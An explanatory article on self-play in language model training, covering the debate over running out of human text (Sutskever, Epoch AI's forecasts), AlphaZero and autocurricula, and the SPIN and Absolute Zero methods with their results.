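# Self-play in language model training and the debate over running out of human data

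## Why human text may run out: Sutskever's claim and Epoch AI's forecast

Self-play trains an AI system by having it learn against, or from, copies or earlier versions of itself. It is best known from board games, where a program can play itself millions of times without studying any human games. Researchers have since tried to apply the method to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly because they worry that human text may run out. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and developers have trained them on more of it almost every year, but the supply is finite. The "data wall" is the point at which training datasets stop growing because there isn't enough useful human text. If self-play works for language, developers could keep improving models past that point by using more computing power.

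### What each stage of training consumes

Training a language model happens in stages, and the stages need very different things from people.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token in text, where a token is the unit that the model reads and writes, about 0.8 of an English word. The text needs no labels, but pretraining requires an enormous amount of it. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, used a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. The result of pretraining is a base model, which can continue a document but is not yet much of an assistant.

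In supervised fine-tuning, the model then imitates example answers to prompts. This takes far less text than pretraining, but somebody has to write or select every example.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not use example answers. People still supply the tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, and the means of checking them, but the model writes the solutions. It earns a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the model may take thousands of steps before it produces a solution, and that the grade on that solution is then the training signal for every step.

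### Sutskever's claim

Sutskever made the best-known statement of the data problem in a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He said that pretraining as we know it "will unquestionably end". Computing power keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, he argued, but data does not, because "we have but one internet". He compared data to a fossil fuel that was created once and that the field is now using up.

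Versions of the talk differ on whether the data has already run out. The trade paper Computing, in *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, quotes Sutskever as saying "now we've run out". In a fuller transcript on the Chinese programming site CSDN, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, he says "we've achieved Peak data" and adds that the existing data will still take the field quite far. The second version is milder and easier to defend, because it means only that the supply has stopped growing, not that developers have used it all.

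Sutskever said he was mostly passing on other people's speculation about what might follow. He mentioned agents (models that act on their own over many steps), synthetic data (text that models generate), and inference-time compute (letting a model reason at length before it answers), with OpenAI's o1 as the recent example of the last. He added that working out what "synthetic data" should mean was a big challenge. He did not name self-play in the talk or in the questions afterwards, and came closest in an aside that the best chess programs are unpredictable even to the best human players. A year later he told Patel that self-play had interested him because it promised models from "compute only, without data", though he thought its older forms were too narrow.

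### Epoch AI's forecast

Sutskever gave no numbers in the talk. Six months earlier, the research group Epoch AI had published some in a rewritten version of *Will we run out of data?*, a paper by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022). The 2024 version compares the stock of public text that people have written with the size of the datasets that developers train on, to estimate when the datasets will be as large as the stock.

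For the stock, the authors began with the indexed web, the part that search engines can find:

raw stock = web pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and one token takes up about 4 bytes. These central estimates imply roughly 440 trillion tokens. The researchers also treated each quantity as a probability distribution and simulated the total, which gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from the page count, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

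Epoch made two adjustments to the raw stock to get what it calls the effective stock. The first reduces the stock, because much web text does little to improve a model. Epoch cites a 2023 experiment in which Marion and colleagues got their best results after discarding 90% of the original crawl. Based on this and similar evidence, Epoch assumed that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is usable. The second adjustment increases the stock, because a model can train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated in 2023 that repetition can make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size in fresh text, with each pass adding less than the one before. Epoch capped the factor at 5, since reaching 15 would take a very wasteful training run.

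For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and tripling the result gives 306 trillion. That is close to Epoch's headline figure of 300 trillion (90% interval 100 to 1,000 trillion), which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) gave in the post announcing the new version.

The demand curve combines two projections with equal weight. One extends the historical trend, in which datasets grew about 2.4-fold a year across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. The other estimates how much text developers would use given the computing power they are likely to have. At the time, the largest datasets held about 10 trillion tokens. At 2.4-fold growth a year, they would pass 300 trillion in a little under four years. Epoch's full model gives a similar date for full use, with a median of 2028 and an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

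Demand for training text is growing so fast that the forecast date depends little on the size of the stock. If Epoch had missed two thirds of the usable text, the corrected date would be only about 15 months later at the historical growth rate. An error in the growth rate would change the date far more.

Epoch's earlier forecast was more pessimistic. In November 2022, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality language data "before 2026". The 2024 post describes the same forecast as "by 2024". Both wordings are fair to the original table, since "by 2024" reflects the medians of its two projections (2024.5 and 2024.1) and "before 2026" reflects their 90% intervals, which end in 2025.

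Two findings about data moved the forecast by four years. The 2022 analysis assumed that high-quality text was about half curated material, such as books and scientific papers, and half web text, which put the stock at about 10 trillion tokens. Later work showed that carefully filtered web text can be better training data than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Models can also be trained on the same text several times without much harm, which added a further factor of 2 to 5. Both findings let researchers get more out of the same internet, which is some reason to expect the current date to move as well.

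### The sum for a single training run

How much text does a given amount of computing power call for? The usual rule is that training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a parameter being one of the adjustable numbers inside the model. With N parameters and D tokens, the compute C is

C = 6 × N × D

For a fixed C, a developer can build a bigger model and show it less text, or the reverse. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the best results come at around 20 tokens per parameter. Setting N = D/20 gives

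C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

The amount of text needed therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. Epoch's median curves cross in 2028, when the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens. By the formula, a training run that used all of it would take 0.3 × (4 × 10¹⁴)², or about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. With the headline figure of 300 trillion tokens, the result is 2.7 × 10²⁸. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs only about 18 trillion tokens.

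The last figure is the relevant one, because Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), which lowers the text requirement further. If half of a 10²⁶ run went to reinforcement learning, 13 trillion tokens would be enough for the rest. By this estimate, some of the strongest models of 2026 needed around 5% of the effective stock.

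This calculation assumes 20 tokens per parameter, but developers often "overtrain" well beyond that ratio because a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run. With r tokens per parameter and training compute C, the number of tokens needed is D = √(r × C / 6). Overtraining by a factor of 5, to 100 tokens per parameter, therefore takes √5 (about 2.2) times as much text for the same compute. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was overtrained about tenfold. For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses in the same LessWrong thread that the best ratio is about 60 tokens per active parameter, having previously assumed 120.

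| Tokens per parameter | Text for a run of 10²⁶ operations | Compute that would use 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (Hoffmann's optimum) | 18 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 60 (Nesov's guess for sparse models) | 32 trillion | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| 100 (overtrained 5 times) | 41 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 200 (overtrained 10 times) | 58 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 2,000 (overtrained 100 times) | 183 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

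Epoch forecasts that the stock of human text would be fully used sooner if models are overtrained, by 2027 with overtraining by a factor of 5 and by 2025 with a factor of 100. The second case was never likely for the largest models, because extra training is most expensive for them.

### Has pretraining ended?

Epoch's forecast depends on training runs continuing to grow, but around 2025 that growth faltered. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and gives two main reasons, neither of them a shortage of text. Companies did not have enough chips to run a much larger training job and serve their customers at the same time, and training models to reason had become a cheaper way to improve them. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, did not expect another run of 10²⁷ operations until 2027.

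If You is right, the crossing at 5 × 10²⁸ operations is unlikely to happen in 2028, because compute would have to grow about fiftyfold in a year or so. Overtrained and sparse models move the date earlier again. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run, in early 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. At 60 tokens per parameter, that is about 120 trillion tokens, or two fifths of the effective stock. Both the compute figure and the token ratio are guesses by Nesov, a forum commenter, so the estimate deserves little weight as a prediction. But it shows how training sets could grow to the size of the stock within a model generation or two, even though the gap looks large today.

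Meanwhile, pretraining has been improving quickly. The standard measure is pretraining loss, which is roughly how poorly a model predicts, on average, the next token of text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's measurements for 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. Reinforcement learning cannot explain the faster decline, because the loss was measured before that stage. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued.

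A Stanford report from the same month reached the opposite conclusion, that scaling is hitting limits, according to the summary by Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*. OpenAI's measurements are more direct evidence about pretraining, but they are narrow because the test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase. A model can get much better at predicting code without improving equally at predicting text about history or law.

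None of this refutes Sutskever's premise about data, because loss can fall without any new human text. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capabilities to better algorithms rather than to more compute alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The forecast that pretraining would soon stop improving models looks wrong so far, but the claim that it could not keep improving them just by adding more internet text has not been refuted.

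### Ways round the wall

In 2022, Epoch's staff put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at only about 20%. Epoch never presented its date for running out of human text as the end of progress, and Villalobos and colleagues discussed each of the possible ways around a shortage.

The most direct way to get more text is to pay people to write it. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. This is impractical for bulk text but makes sense for small amounts of expert material, which now has a market. 姚 (2026) reports in *大模型竞争进入下半场* that Snorkel AI, which sells ready-made expert datasets, reached a valuation above $3.5 billion in 2026. Developers are also seeking text that never reached the web. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reports that AI companies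 have been buying used books in orders of between a thousand and a million copies. The supply of text also varies widely by language. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, according to Stan (2026) in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, and Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

Private text is a much larger reserve. Epoch estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that adding them to the indexed web could bring the total to 3 quadrillion. Demand grows so fast that even this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Training on private messages would also be a serious breach of privacy, and ownership of the data is split among rival companies.

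Epoch estimates that images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and video to 1,350 trillion, which it judged too little to prevent a bottleneck. Scientific data such as genome sequences exists in far larger quantities, but it is unclear how much a language model would learn from it. The effective stock of text already accounts for repeated training on the same data, so repetition can't be counted as an additional source.

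Developers could also keep enlarging the model while holding the dataset fixed, which Villalobos and colleagues call "undertraining." Using a simple calculation, they estimate that this could improve a model by up to as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would under ordinary scaling, before the gains level off.

Efficiency gains look more likely to offset a shortage of human text now than they did in 2024. Epoch cited an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year. It suggested that if enough of this gain came from learning more per token, it could make up for running out of human text. Anthropic's disclosures are consistent with that suggestion, though they do not separate savings in data from savings in compute.

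The remaining option is synthetic data, which Epoch counted among the most promising. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. There is plenty of such text, but its quality is a problem, because models trained repeatedly on other models' output can lose the rarer features of human writing and become steadily more uniform. Mixing in human text reduces the damage. Synthetic data had worked best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics, programming and games. Epoch's examples include AlphaZero, which learned board games by self-play. Epoch left open whether this success would extend to ordinary language, where checking is hard.

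RLVR, which belongs to the successful group, reduces the need for human text because the model writes its own solutions and an automatic check discards the bad ones. But arguably it only replaces a shortage of text with a shortage of tasks. RLVR needs tasks that come with a reliable check, and people have mostly had to supply these too, such as competition problems with known answers and programming exercises with tests. Such tasks are much scarcer than plain text. A developer can reuse them, but once a model solves a task on every attempt, every attempt earns the same reward and the model learns nothing more from it. Sutskever told Patel that each long attempt yields a relatively small amount of learning, so a stronger model with a larger training budget will get through a fixed collection of problems quickly. Absolute Zero, a 2025 paper on a method in which the model invents its own tasks,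 cites this scarcity as a reason to stop relying on people to write them.

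## Self-play from board games to SPIN

The best evidence that a program can become very good without human examples comes from board games. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random moves and learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

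For any position, AlphaZero's neural network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. The program chooses a move by simulating continuations, mostly along lines the network rates highly, and this search usually finds better moves than the network's probabilities alone would give. The same network plays both sides. The rules of the game determine the result, which is scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then shifts the network's estimates towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards the search's choices. The updated network plays the next games.

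Self-play works in board games for three reasons. First, the rules are fixed and a computer can apply them perfectly, so the supply of games is limited only by hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games and only 64 to learn from them. Second, the winner is certain, so the program can't raise its score by persuading a judge that it played well. Third, the program plays a copy of itself, so it wins about as often as it loses at every stage of training. Against a much stronger or weaker opponent, it would lose or win with almost any moves, and the results would give it little information about which moves are better.

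A conversation has no rules that settle who won it, which is the main obstacle to using the same method on language models.

### Sutskever's early case for self-play

Before AlphaZero appeared, Ilya Sutskever was already making a much larger claim for self-play. In a June 2017 email to Elon Musk and others, which OpenAI (2024) later published, he called it "a key path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across the board). He argued that agents in a shared environment always face a challenge of exactly the right level because they have to outsmart one another. Just as children find other children challenging, he argued, superintelligent machines would challenge one another, so the agents would always have more to learn. A month later he predicted that researchers with enough computing power would find the algorithm for AGI within two to four years of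 experiments in "a competitive multiagent simulation".

Sutskever also made the argument at conferences. The programme of Sentient Technologies' *Metalearning Symposium* (2017) lists his 20-minute talk "Self-Play". In the abstract of *Meta Learning and Self Play*, a talk from the same period, he recommended the method as "a way of converting compute into data", years before he warned that the field has only one internet.

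*Ilya Sutskever's Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018* (Hart, 2018) records a later version, in which Sutskever summed up the appeal of an evenly matched opponent by saying, "You always win 50% of the time." OpenAI had trained simulated sumo wrestlers by self-play, and a wrestler left alone in the ring could keep its balance fairly well while random forces pushed it. But Sutskever acknowledged that nobody had yet taken an agent out of its self-play environment and fine-tuned it for a useful task that it could not have learned otherwise.

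### The autocurriculum thesis

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) develops a similar intuition into a general thesis. It begins with a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player who places white stones turns this into Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years. On the same grid, each player now has to deal with an opponent who is also learning.

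Leibo and colleagues call the result an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that arises as agents adapt to one another. When one player finds a better strategy, the other player's old strategy stops working. The other player's new strategy then changes the problem for the first, and so on. Without this process, researchers have to design each new training environment by hand, a bottleneck the paper calls the "problem problem".

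Competition doesn't always produce progress. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, agents can go from rock to paper to scissors and back without improving. Self-play can fall into the same loop if a program loses the ability to beat its earlier versions. Most successful systems therefore also train against a varied set of old opponents, although AlphaZero succeeded while training against only its latest version.

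OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is a vivid example of an autocurriculum. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) put two teams in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers scored the opposite. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. Neither team scored for touching the objects, but both learned to use them.

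| Games played (approximate) | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers | Use ramps to jump into the shelter |
| 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter |
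| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building the shelter |

The researchers had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. Box surfing was possible only because the simulator let agents push themselves along while standing on a box. Fewer stages appeared when the environment had less random variation, and the paper reports no seventh stage. Baker and colleagues also tested the transfer that Sutskever had said was missing. On several tests of skills such as navigation and construction, agents that had played hide-and-seek did better than agents trained from scratch, but they describe the differences as "not drastic".

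From the thesis one can draw three conditions for an autocurriculum that produces lasting progress:

1. Several agents adapt. They can be copies or earlier versions of one agent, as in AlphaZero.
2. The challenges come from the other agents, and not from a designer or a fixed dataset.
3. The difficulty keeps rising, instead of levelling off or going round in circles.

AlphaZero met all three conditions throughout its training. Hide-and-seek also met them, but its difficulty stopped rising after the sixth stage.

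### How SPIN works

Seven years after Sutskever's email, Chen, Deng and colleagues applied self-play to a language model in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). To their knowledge, they were the first to do so. Their method, SPIN, starts with a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning and reuses the prompts and answers from that stage. In each round, the current model writes its own answer to every prompt. SPIN then trains a copy of that model to prefer the dataset's answers to the ones the model wrote. The trained copy writes the answers in the next round.

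Let y be the dataset's answer to a prompt and y′ the old model's answer. SPIN minimises the average of

ℓ( λ × log[p_new(y) / p_old(y)] − λ × log[p_new(y′) / p_old(y′)] ), where ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t))

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old models give to an answer, and λ is a positive number that controls how far the model moves in one round. The loss is low when the new model has raised the probability of the dataset's answer by a larger factor than it has raised the probability of the old model's answer.

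Suppose the old model gives the dataset's answer a probability of 0.01 and its own answer 0.05. Real answers have far smaller probabilities, but the loss depends only on the ratios of new to old probabilities. The new model starts as a copy, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 0.02 and 0.04, the ratios are 2 and 0.8. With λ = 1, the loss falls to log(1 + 0.8/2), about 0.34.

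This is close to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. With the ℓ above, the two losses have much the same form. SPIN needs no judge, because it always treats the dataset's answer as the better one. It also repeats the process against a new opponent each round. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the dataset's answers may be no better than the model's own, in which case the training signal is misleading.

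### When the training stops

Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN can keep improving the model until its answers have exactly the same distribution as the dataset's, provided that λ is suitable. At that point, no new model can achieve a lower loss than the old one. Swapping y and y′ makes no difference on average, and because ℓ is convex, any reduction in loss on one pair comes with at least as large an increase on the swapped pair. The proof assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly, which is an idealisation.

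A second theorem gives the result of one round, if training finds the lowest possible loss:

p_new ∝ p_old × (p_data / p_old)^(1/λ)

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The old model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while in the data each appears half the time. With λ = 2, the first answer gets a weight of 0.8 × √(0.5/0.8) = 0.632 and the second gets 0.2 × √(0.5/0.2) = 0.316. Dividing each weight by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.33. The next round gives 0.59 and 0.41, and the one after that 0.54 and 0.46. The ratio of the two probabilities falls from 4 to 2, then 1.41, then 1.19, so each round changes the model less than the one before.

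The formula describes the direction of training better than the size of the steps. With λ = 1 the model would match the data after a single round, and with λ below 0.5 it would overshoot by more each round. Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in all but the last round. In the example, that would turn odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the first answer into odds of about 262,000 to 1 against it. Their model did not overshoot like this, presumably because two passes over the data at a low learning rate stop far short of the lowest possible loss.

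### What the experiments found

The starting model was zephyr-7b-sft-full, a 7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues from the UltraChat dataset. Chen and colleagues used 50,000 of the prompts and ran four rounds in about 36 hours on eight GPUs. They measured progress by the average score on six tests from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and by MT-Bench, which scores answers to open-ended questions out of 10.

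| | Leaderboard average | Gain | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | | 5.94 |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | 2.66 | 6.46 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | 1.32 | 6.65 |
| Round 3 | 62.97 | 0.85 | 6.78 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | 0.19 | not reported |

Two of the six tests account for more than three quarters of the leaderboard gain. Scores rose from 26.76 to 38.97 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 43.73 to 54.90 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The model got slightly worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This would make sense if SPIN mostly changes how a model answers and adds little to its knowledge.

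Chen and colleagues took the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was reaching its limit. But they had cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 for the last round. Both changes make the steps smaller, so the final gain of 0.19 is weak evidence of a limit.

In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) later re-ran SPIN for five rounds on the same starting model, again with 50,000 UltraChat examples. The average score over ten tests was 38.56 before training and 40.07, 39.84, 41.14, 40.92 and 40.62 after successive rounds, peaking in the third. They attribute the instability to a vanishing training signal. If the old model's answer is identical to the dataset's, the loss is log 2 whatever the new model does, so training on that pair doesn't change the model.

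Wang and colleagues also found that the loss can fall while the dataset's answer remains less likely than the model's old answer. In the example with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04, the loss has halved, but the model is still twice as likely to write its old answer. In nearly half of their training samples, the dataset's answer had the higher reward but the lower probability.

The same starting model scored 61.31 on the leaderboard when trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs of answers judged by GPT-4. SPIN scored just below that after one round and above it after two, with no new judgements. The preference data still helped, because applying DPO after four rounds of SPIN raised the average from 63.16 to 64.05.

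It is less clear that SPIN beats ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that another pass of fine-tuning on UltraChat lowered the leaderboard average to 57.23. But on the ten tests Wang and colleagues used, fine-tuning on all 200,000 examples raised the average to 42.01, higher than any round of SPIN. The results also differ on GSM8K, where extra fine-tuning lowered the score by about a point in one paper and raised it by 16 points in the other. With the same 50,000 examples, Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 40.65, half a point below SPIN's best round.

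Li and colleagues compared the methods on two Qwen3 models and a Mistral model. After three rounds, SPIN's average score on their four main tests was within 0.2 points of plain fine-tuning's. Those tests did not include GSM8K and TruthfulQA, where SPIN had gained most. Both groups were proposing replacements for SPIN, so they had little reason to tune it carefully. SPIN probably does improve a model, but its advantage over well-tuned fine-tuning looks small.

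### Whose answers set the ceiling?

Chen and colleagues concede that a fixed target limits the model's performance. They suggest that a target that changes over time might let the model pass this limit, perhaps even reaching superhuman level. Li and colleagues derive the same limit theoretically. They show that SPIN is a form of imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert, and conclude that repeated rounds can't take the model beyond what it imitates.

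The SPIN paper describes its target responses as human, but OpenAI's models wrote them. The experiment used dialogues from UltraChat, a dataset that *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023) introduced as an attempt to cover the breadth of conversations people might have with an AI assistant. Chen and colleagues mention in their description of the experiment that UltraChat's roughly 1.4 million dialogues came from OpenAI's Turbo APIs.

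In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel, and the "ground truth" answer begins "I don't have access to current data", as a chatbot's answer might. The starting model had replied with precise percentages that it had probably made up. After one round of SPIN, it also opened with a disclaimer. This answer is better, but the small model learned to give it by imitating a stronger one. SPIN needs no feedback from the stronger model during training only because that model's answers are already in the dataset. The experiment therefore can't show whether SPIN would bring a model up to the level of human experts. As a response to the data wall, SPIN gets more out of an existing dataset but still depends on people or another model to supply it.

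### Is SPIN an autocurriculum?

SPIN meets the condition about several adapting agents only in the loose sense that AlphaZero does, since a single model trains against its own earlier version. The opponent's answers change each round, so the new model has new answers to distinguish from the data. But the opponent never sets a task, and the prompts and the answers that count as good stay the same. A stronger SPIN opponent only leaves the new model with a smaller difference to correct, whereas a hider who locks the ramps forces the seekers to invent a new strategy.

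The task gets harder for a while, as the old model's answers become more difficult to distinguish from the dataset's, but only up to a limit. Sutskever valued self-play because an evenly matched agent wins half its games and always has more to learn. In SPIN, however, once a model can do no better than chance at telling the two sets of answers apart, it has matched the data and has nothing left to learn from the method.

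## Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, compare RLVR's dependence on human-made tasks with pretraining's dependence on human text, citing Sutskever's talk and Epoch AI's forecast. They also argue that even if human-made tasks were plentiful, a system that had surpassed people might learn little from any task that people could set.

"Absolute Zero" lets a model invent its own tasks. The same network acts as a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which attempts them. A program checks the results. Unlike SPIN's prompts, these problems are not fixed in advance.

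### The loop

Zhao and colleagues built the Absolute Zero Reasoner around short Python programs. Each task comes from a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input.

1. The proposer sees six earlier tasks and writes a new program and an input, under instructions to make them different from the examples.
2. Python runs the program twice. The task survives only if the program returns a value without an error, gives the same output both times and avoids a list of banned modules, such as those for random numbers and dates.
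3. The system hides the program, the input or the output.
4. The solver tries to supply the hidden part.
5. Python checks the answer.
6. A reinforcement learning update adjusts the network, using the rewards from both roles.

Valid tasks go into a store that supplies examples for later steps. The store began with one hand-written program, which returns its input unchanged. The base model wrote the other starting tasks before training. The solver then worked through up to 96,000 tasks over 500 steps, with 64 tasks of each type per step.

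A small program shows how the three types differ:

```
def f(numbers):
    return sum(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 1)
```

For example, a program might add up the odd numbers in a list, so the input [3, 4, 5] gives 8. In deduction, the solver gets the program and the input and has to work out the output. In abduction, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces 8. Both [1, 7] and [3, 4, 5] are correct, because Python runs the program on the solver's input and compares only the outputs.

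Induction needs more than one example, since countless programs turn [3, 4, 5] into 8. The proposer takes an existing program and writes ten inputs for it, plus a short message as a hint. The solver sees the message and five of the input-output pairs, and must write a program that gets all ten right. A program that only listed the five visible answers would fail on the other five.

The answer key can't be wrong in this design, because the right answer is defined as whatever Python returns. Human-made collections are less reliable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, reports errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard programming test. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) applies the design to video, training a questioner and a solver with a program that computes both rewards without a judge model.

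### What the proposer earns

To score a proposed task, the system has the current solver attempt it eight times. If s is the share of successful attempts, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

A task the solver gets right in two of eight tries therefore earns 0.75, and one it gets right in six earns 0.25. A task it always or never solves earns nothing, because the solver would learn nothing from it.

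Zhao and colleagues describe this as a reward for moderate difficulty, but the highest score, 0.875, goes to a task with a single success. Aiming for exactly one success is risky, though, because the solver may well fail all eight times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

where the second term removes the cases with no success at all. This is largest, at about 0.65, when p is about 0.26. A task with p = 1/8 earns 0.53 on average and one with p = 1/2 earns 0.50. So the reward favours tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. Once the solver has improved enough to succeed nine times in ten, the same task is worth only 0.10, and the proposer has to find something harder.

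The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. A proposal that fails the checks in step 2 also gets −1. Before the update, the system compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type, so that one type doesn't dominate just because it is easier.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran the published code and found that the tasks did get harder during training. They also tried a different reward, which peaked when the solver succeeded half the time. Validation accuracy was 2% lower, which suggests that the exact shape of the reward does not matter much.

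### Results against models trained on human problems

Most of the experiments started from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Zhao and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter base model and a "coder" version with extra pretraining on code. They tested each on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, and the overall score is the mean of the programming average and the mathematics average. The other models in the table were trained with reinforcement learning on problems that people had collected.

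| Base model | Further training | Human-made examples | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 7B | None | | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Plain 7B | Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Plain 7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Plain 7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Coder 7B | None | | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coder 7B | AceCoder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
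| Coder 7B | Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The headline claim is that Absolute Zero scored 50.4, 1.8 points above the best earlier model, Open-Reasoner-Zero. But Absolute Zero started from a coder base model, while Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the plain one. When both start from the plain base, Open-Reasoner-Zero scores 1.8 points higher. Among models built on the coder base, Absolute Zero leads the next best by about 6 points, but that model trained only on programming problems, and most of the gap is in mathematics.

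On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Absolute Zero raised the overall score from 16.0 to 19.2, while SimpleRL-Zoo reached 20.5 with human problems. The results suggest that self-written tasks worked about as well as a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of human ones. That is impressive for a method that needs no human problems, but it doesn't show that self-written tasks are better. It also doesn't show that human problems were running short at this scale, since 57,000 were enough for the strongest rival.

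Zhao and colleagues emphasize the transfer from code to mathematics. Their models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics without training on any mathematics problems, while six competing models trained on human programming problems gained an average of 0.65. But four of those six started from an instruction-tuned model that already scored 37.0 in mathematics, so they had less room to improve. The two that started from the coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than Absolute Zero's 15.2.

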